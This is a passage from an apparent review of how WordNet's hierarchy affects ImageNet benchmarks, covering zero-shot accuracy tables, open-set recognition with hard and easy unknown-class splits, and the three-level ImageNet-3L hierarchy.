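| Method | Old test, smallest set | New test, 500 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest training class | 20.3% | 1.2% |
| ConSE | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| DeViSE, by Frome and colleagues | 5.3% | 11.2% |
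| ESZSL | 6.4% | 13.5% |
| ADGPM, which uses WordNet's links | 26.6% | 14.1% |

ADGPM looked four times as good as ESZSL on the old test, but the two are almost level on the new one. ConSE and DeViSE also swap places. So the old ranking depended heavily on which classes were in the test. The new test also depends on WordNet, because the ratio uses WordNet distances, and a different hierarchy would select other classes. Poor pictures can't explain why the trick stopped working, because the new pictures are clearer than the old ones.

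The old sets stayed in use, however. For example, *Recognizing Unseen Objects via Multimodal Intensive Knowledge Graph Propagation* (2023) reports results on "2-hops" and "3-hops" under their original names.

### Noticing that a class is unknown

An ordinary classifier always names one of its classes, even for a picture that shows none of them. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested whether networks trained on ImageNet-1k can tell such pictures apart from the rest. They took unknown classes from a cleaned version of the full collection with about 11,000 classes. For each unknown class u, they added up its WordNet distances to all 1,000 known classes:

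D(u) = Σₖ d(u, k)

They then sorted the unknown classes by this total and selected 1,000 close to the known classes as a hard set and 1,000 far from them as an easy set.

Each picture gets a score for how familiar it looks. For this score, Vaze and colleagues used the network's highest class score before conversion into probabilities. They measured success by the AUROC, the chance that a random picture of a known class scores higher than a random picture of an unknown class. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

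The choice of unknown classes affects the result much more than their number does. A ResNet-50 reached 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard one, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes lowered the result by only about 0.6 points.

Adding up all 1,000 distances is a crude way to find similar classes. An unseen breed of retriever would be two links from each of the five known retrievers, which ought to make it hard to recognise as new. But it would also be deep in the hierarchy, far from the 518 artefact classes, so its total could be higher than that of a shallow class with no close relative among the 1,000. A measure based on the nearest known class would sort some classes differently.

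But the broad finding doesn't depend on WordNet. For bird photographs, Vaze and colleagues chose the unknown species by visual attributes such as bill shape and breast colour. The same scoring method reached 88.3% on species less similar to the known ones and 79.3% on more similar species. For aircraft, the figures were 90.7% and 82.3%. Both gaps are larger than the one on ImageNet, perhaps because labelled attributes measure similarity better than summed path lengths.

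Networks that were more accurate on the known classes were generally also better at detecting unknown ones, with a correlation of 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. A vision transformer did not fit this pattern, but it had been pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, including categories from the "unknown" sets. Models trained on large collections of web images present the same problem, because hardly any ImageNet class is certain to be new to them.

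### Rebuilding the tree with three levels

Park, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition*, wanted to test classifiers that label each picture at three levels of detail, such as dog, corgi and Pembroke. WordNet makes this awkward because ImageNet's classes are 5 to 19 levels deep and 30% of them have more than one route to the top. Nodes at the same depth can also differ greatly in breadth, as "teddy" and "conveyance" do.

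Park and colleagues' rebuilt hierarchy, ImageNet-3L, has 20 broad groups, 127 narrower ones and 505 classes. They removed abstract nodes such as "entity" and "whole", which mean little for recognising pictures. They also removed branches that don't reach three levels, and chains in which every node has only one child, because the broadest label then determines the other two. Where several nodes could serve as the middle level, they preferred the one with the most classes below it, choosing parrot (four classes) over cockatoo (one). ChatGPT suggested refinements, which people then reviewed.

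ImageNet-3L leaves out almost half of ImageNet-1k's classes. Its 20 broad groups include no cats, bears, food or landscapes. It keeps 100 of the 118 dog breeds, which make up 20% of its classes, up from 12% in ImageNet-1k. Average accuracy therefore depends even more on telling dog breeds apart than it does on ImageNet-1k.

The broad level is called "basic", after Rosch, but Park and colleagues write that it mostly follows the level above, which Rosch called superordinate. Furniture, for example, is one of the 20 groups. There are also some plain errors, such as listing the boathouse as a religious building beside the church and the mosque.

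Park and colleagues used the new hierarchy to study training with incomplete labels. They removed the finer labels from many training pictures, mainly those that CLIP misclassified, to imitate annotators who can't always name the exact class. 33% of the pictures kept all three labels, and 39% kept just the broadest.

Park and colleagues adapted an existing method, H-CAST, to such labels. It was right at all three levels for 57.6% of the test pictures and named the broad group correctly for 93.5%, so most of its failures were at the finer levels. When they also trained it to match written descriptions of the pictures, with phrases such as "short legs", the share with all three levels right rose to 63.2%.

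They repeated the comparison on 120 mammal classes with WordNet's original nodes. The descriptions still raised accuracy on the exact class from 63.5% to 67.7%, so their benefit doesn't depend on the tidier tree. But the original hierarchy was a poor basis for scoring whole paths, because one of its levels contains only three nodes and many classes have no node there. Both versions of the method scored 0% at that level.
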